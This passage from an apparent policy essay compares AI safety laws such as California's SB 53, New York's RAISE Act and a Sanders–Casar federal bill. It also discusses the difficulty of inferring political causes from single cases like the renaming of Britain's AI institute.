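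California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe in a way that people can accept without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Its threshold of 50 people is about the size of the industrial accidents for which Britain's HSE has a special test. The law also mentions models that evade their developers' control, which is a concern of existential risk researchers, but on a scale that a sceptical legislator could accept. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 before the act took effect.

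Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in their federal bill. According to the magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, it would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Both men are on the American left and usually criticize corporate power. Their bill combines the egalitarian politics, hostility to big business and fear of worldwide catastrophe that Douglas and Wildavsky expected to find together.

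New evidence could explain the bill, since Sanders and Casar introduced it two months after the attack by Mythos 5 and the letter from company staff. The midterm elections, then two months away, could also explain it. Knowing when Sanders and Casar each began drafting the bill would help separate these explanations.

A reader who looks only at four bills about advanced AI would overestimate the influence of existential risk researchers, because legislators deal with other harms elsewhere. The EU requires rights assessments for some high-risk systems, and California passed its rules for companion chatbots in the same year as SB 53. A legislator can vote for both kinds of law without deciding which community is right.

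### Inferring causes from single cases

Each of these episodes happened once, and usually several things changed together. We can't test whether Britain would still have renamed its institute in 2025 under a different American president. The comparison with Japan and Canada helps, but it covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because the news covers institutes that were renamed but not those that ignored the same pressure. Anyone who studied only the renamed ones would conclude that politicians can easily change what experts work on. A fairer study would start with every government AI institute that existed in 2023 and follow all of them.

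Names and official remits are also poor guides to what people believe. A researcher at the British institute could have kept worrying about bias after February 2025, and another might have always thought bias was somebody else's job. Comparing the institute's publications and budgets from before and after that date would show whether its work had changed. Finding out whether beliefs had changed would require interviewing the same staff before and after, including those who left.
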